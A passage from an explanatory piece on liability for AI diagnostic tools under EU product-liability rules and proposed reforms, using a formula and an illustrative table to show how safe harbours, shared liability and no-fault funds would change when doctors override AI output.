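1. the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
2. the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
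3. the patient shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

A plausible but wrong diagnosis is hardly an obvious malfunction, so the most useful rule in such cases may be the one for complex technology. If that complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

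The maker's liability to the patient isn't reduced because someone else, such as a doctor who failed to override the output, also contributed to the harm. The maker also can't exclude that liability by contract, so a licence like the one in *Sampson* wouldn't defeat the patient's claim. The maker could still try to recover some of the compensation from the doctor or hospital under national law. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

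None of this helps a patient whose doctor rejected a correct output, because the software wasn't defective. That patient still has to prove negligence under national law.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims involving AI easier. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters less for decision support because the proposal's recitals excluded cases where AI only advised a person who then made the decision, since the harm could be traced to that person in the usual way.

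### How reforms would affect the choice to override

Most proposals for reform focus on who pays the patient, but they would also change how willing doctors are to override. The table compares several rules by applying the nurse's formula from section nine, *r* > (*E* + *F*) / (*F* + *G*), to a doctor who considers only their own interests. It keeps the effort of overriding (*E*) at 0.5 and uses invented penalties for wrongly overriding (*F*) and wrongly accepting (*G*).

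| Rule | *F* | *G* | How sure the doctor must be that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with equal penalties for both errors | 10 | 10 | 53% |
| Safe harbour for following an approved tool | 10 | 0 | Never worth overriding |
| Safe harbour for rejecting a tool | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| Maker pays half when its output was wrong | 10 | 5 | 70% |
| Hospital pays half for either error | 5 | 5 | 55% |
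| No-fault fund, with mild professional discipline | 1 | 1 | 75% |

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Protecting doctors who follow an approved tool would speed up its adoption but push them to accept everything it recommends (see section two). Protecting doctors who reject a tool, which the American Medical Association wants, would let them ignore a good warning on a slight suspicion.

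A better version of the rule would protect a doctor who follows or overrides the output, as long as the doctor recorded a specific reason and a reasonable colleague could have agreed with the choice. Both choices would then require the same paperwork, and the doctor should override once the output seems 50% likely to be wrong. Someone would have to check a sample of the recorded reasons, as with any rule that requires them.

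Sharing liability with the maker gives doctors less reason to override its output. The maker pays only when the output was wrong, so the doctor's penalty falls for accepting bad advice but not for rejecting good advice. In the table, this raises the threshold from 53% to 70%. The EU's directive could have a mild version of this effect if patients start suing makers instead of doctors. The reform may still be worthwhile, because more patients would get compensation and makers would have a stronger reason to prevent errors. But hospitals can't assume that the new rules will encourage doctors to keep catching mistakes.

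Sharing liability with the hospital avoids this problem, because the hospital pays whichever way the doctor went wrong. The hospital can also make overriding easier, for example by dropping a form or hiring another radiologist. Hospitals will object to the cost, but they might not end up paying more. Suppose doctors, the hospital and makers each pay for 40 of 120 injuries a year. If AI halves the injuries, each share falls to 20, so a hospital that takes over the doctors' share still pays for 40.

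A no-fault fund pays injured patients whether or not anyone was negligent. New Zealand has such a scheme for treatment injuries, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. A fund for AI injuries would help people who now can't get compensation from either the doctor or the tool's maker, including a patient whose careful doctor followed a wrong output from a reasonable tool.

With a no-fault fund, lawsuits would no longer push doctors towards either choice, but small inconveniences would matter more. In the table, half a unit of effort barely affects a doctor facing large penalties, but it raises the threshold to 75% when the penalties are small. A country with such a fund would have even more reason to make overrides easy. It could also charge hospitals and makers according to the injuries they contribute to, which would give them a financial reason to find out which overrides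 and acceptances went wrong.
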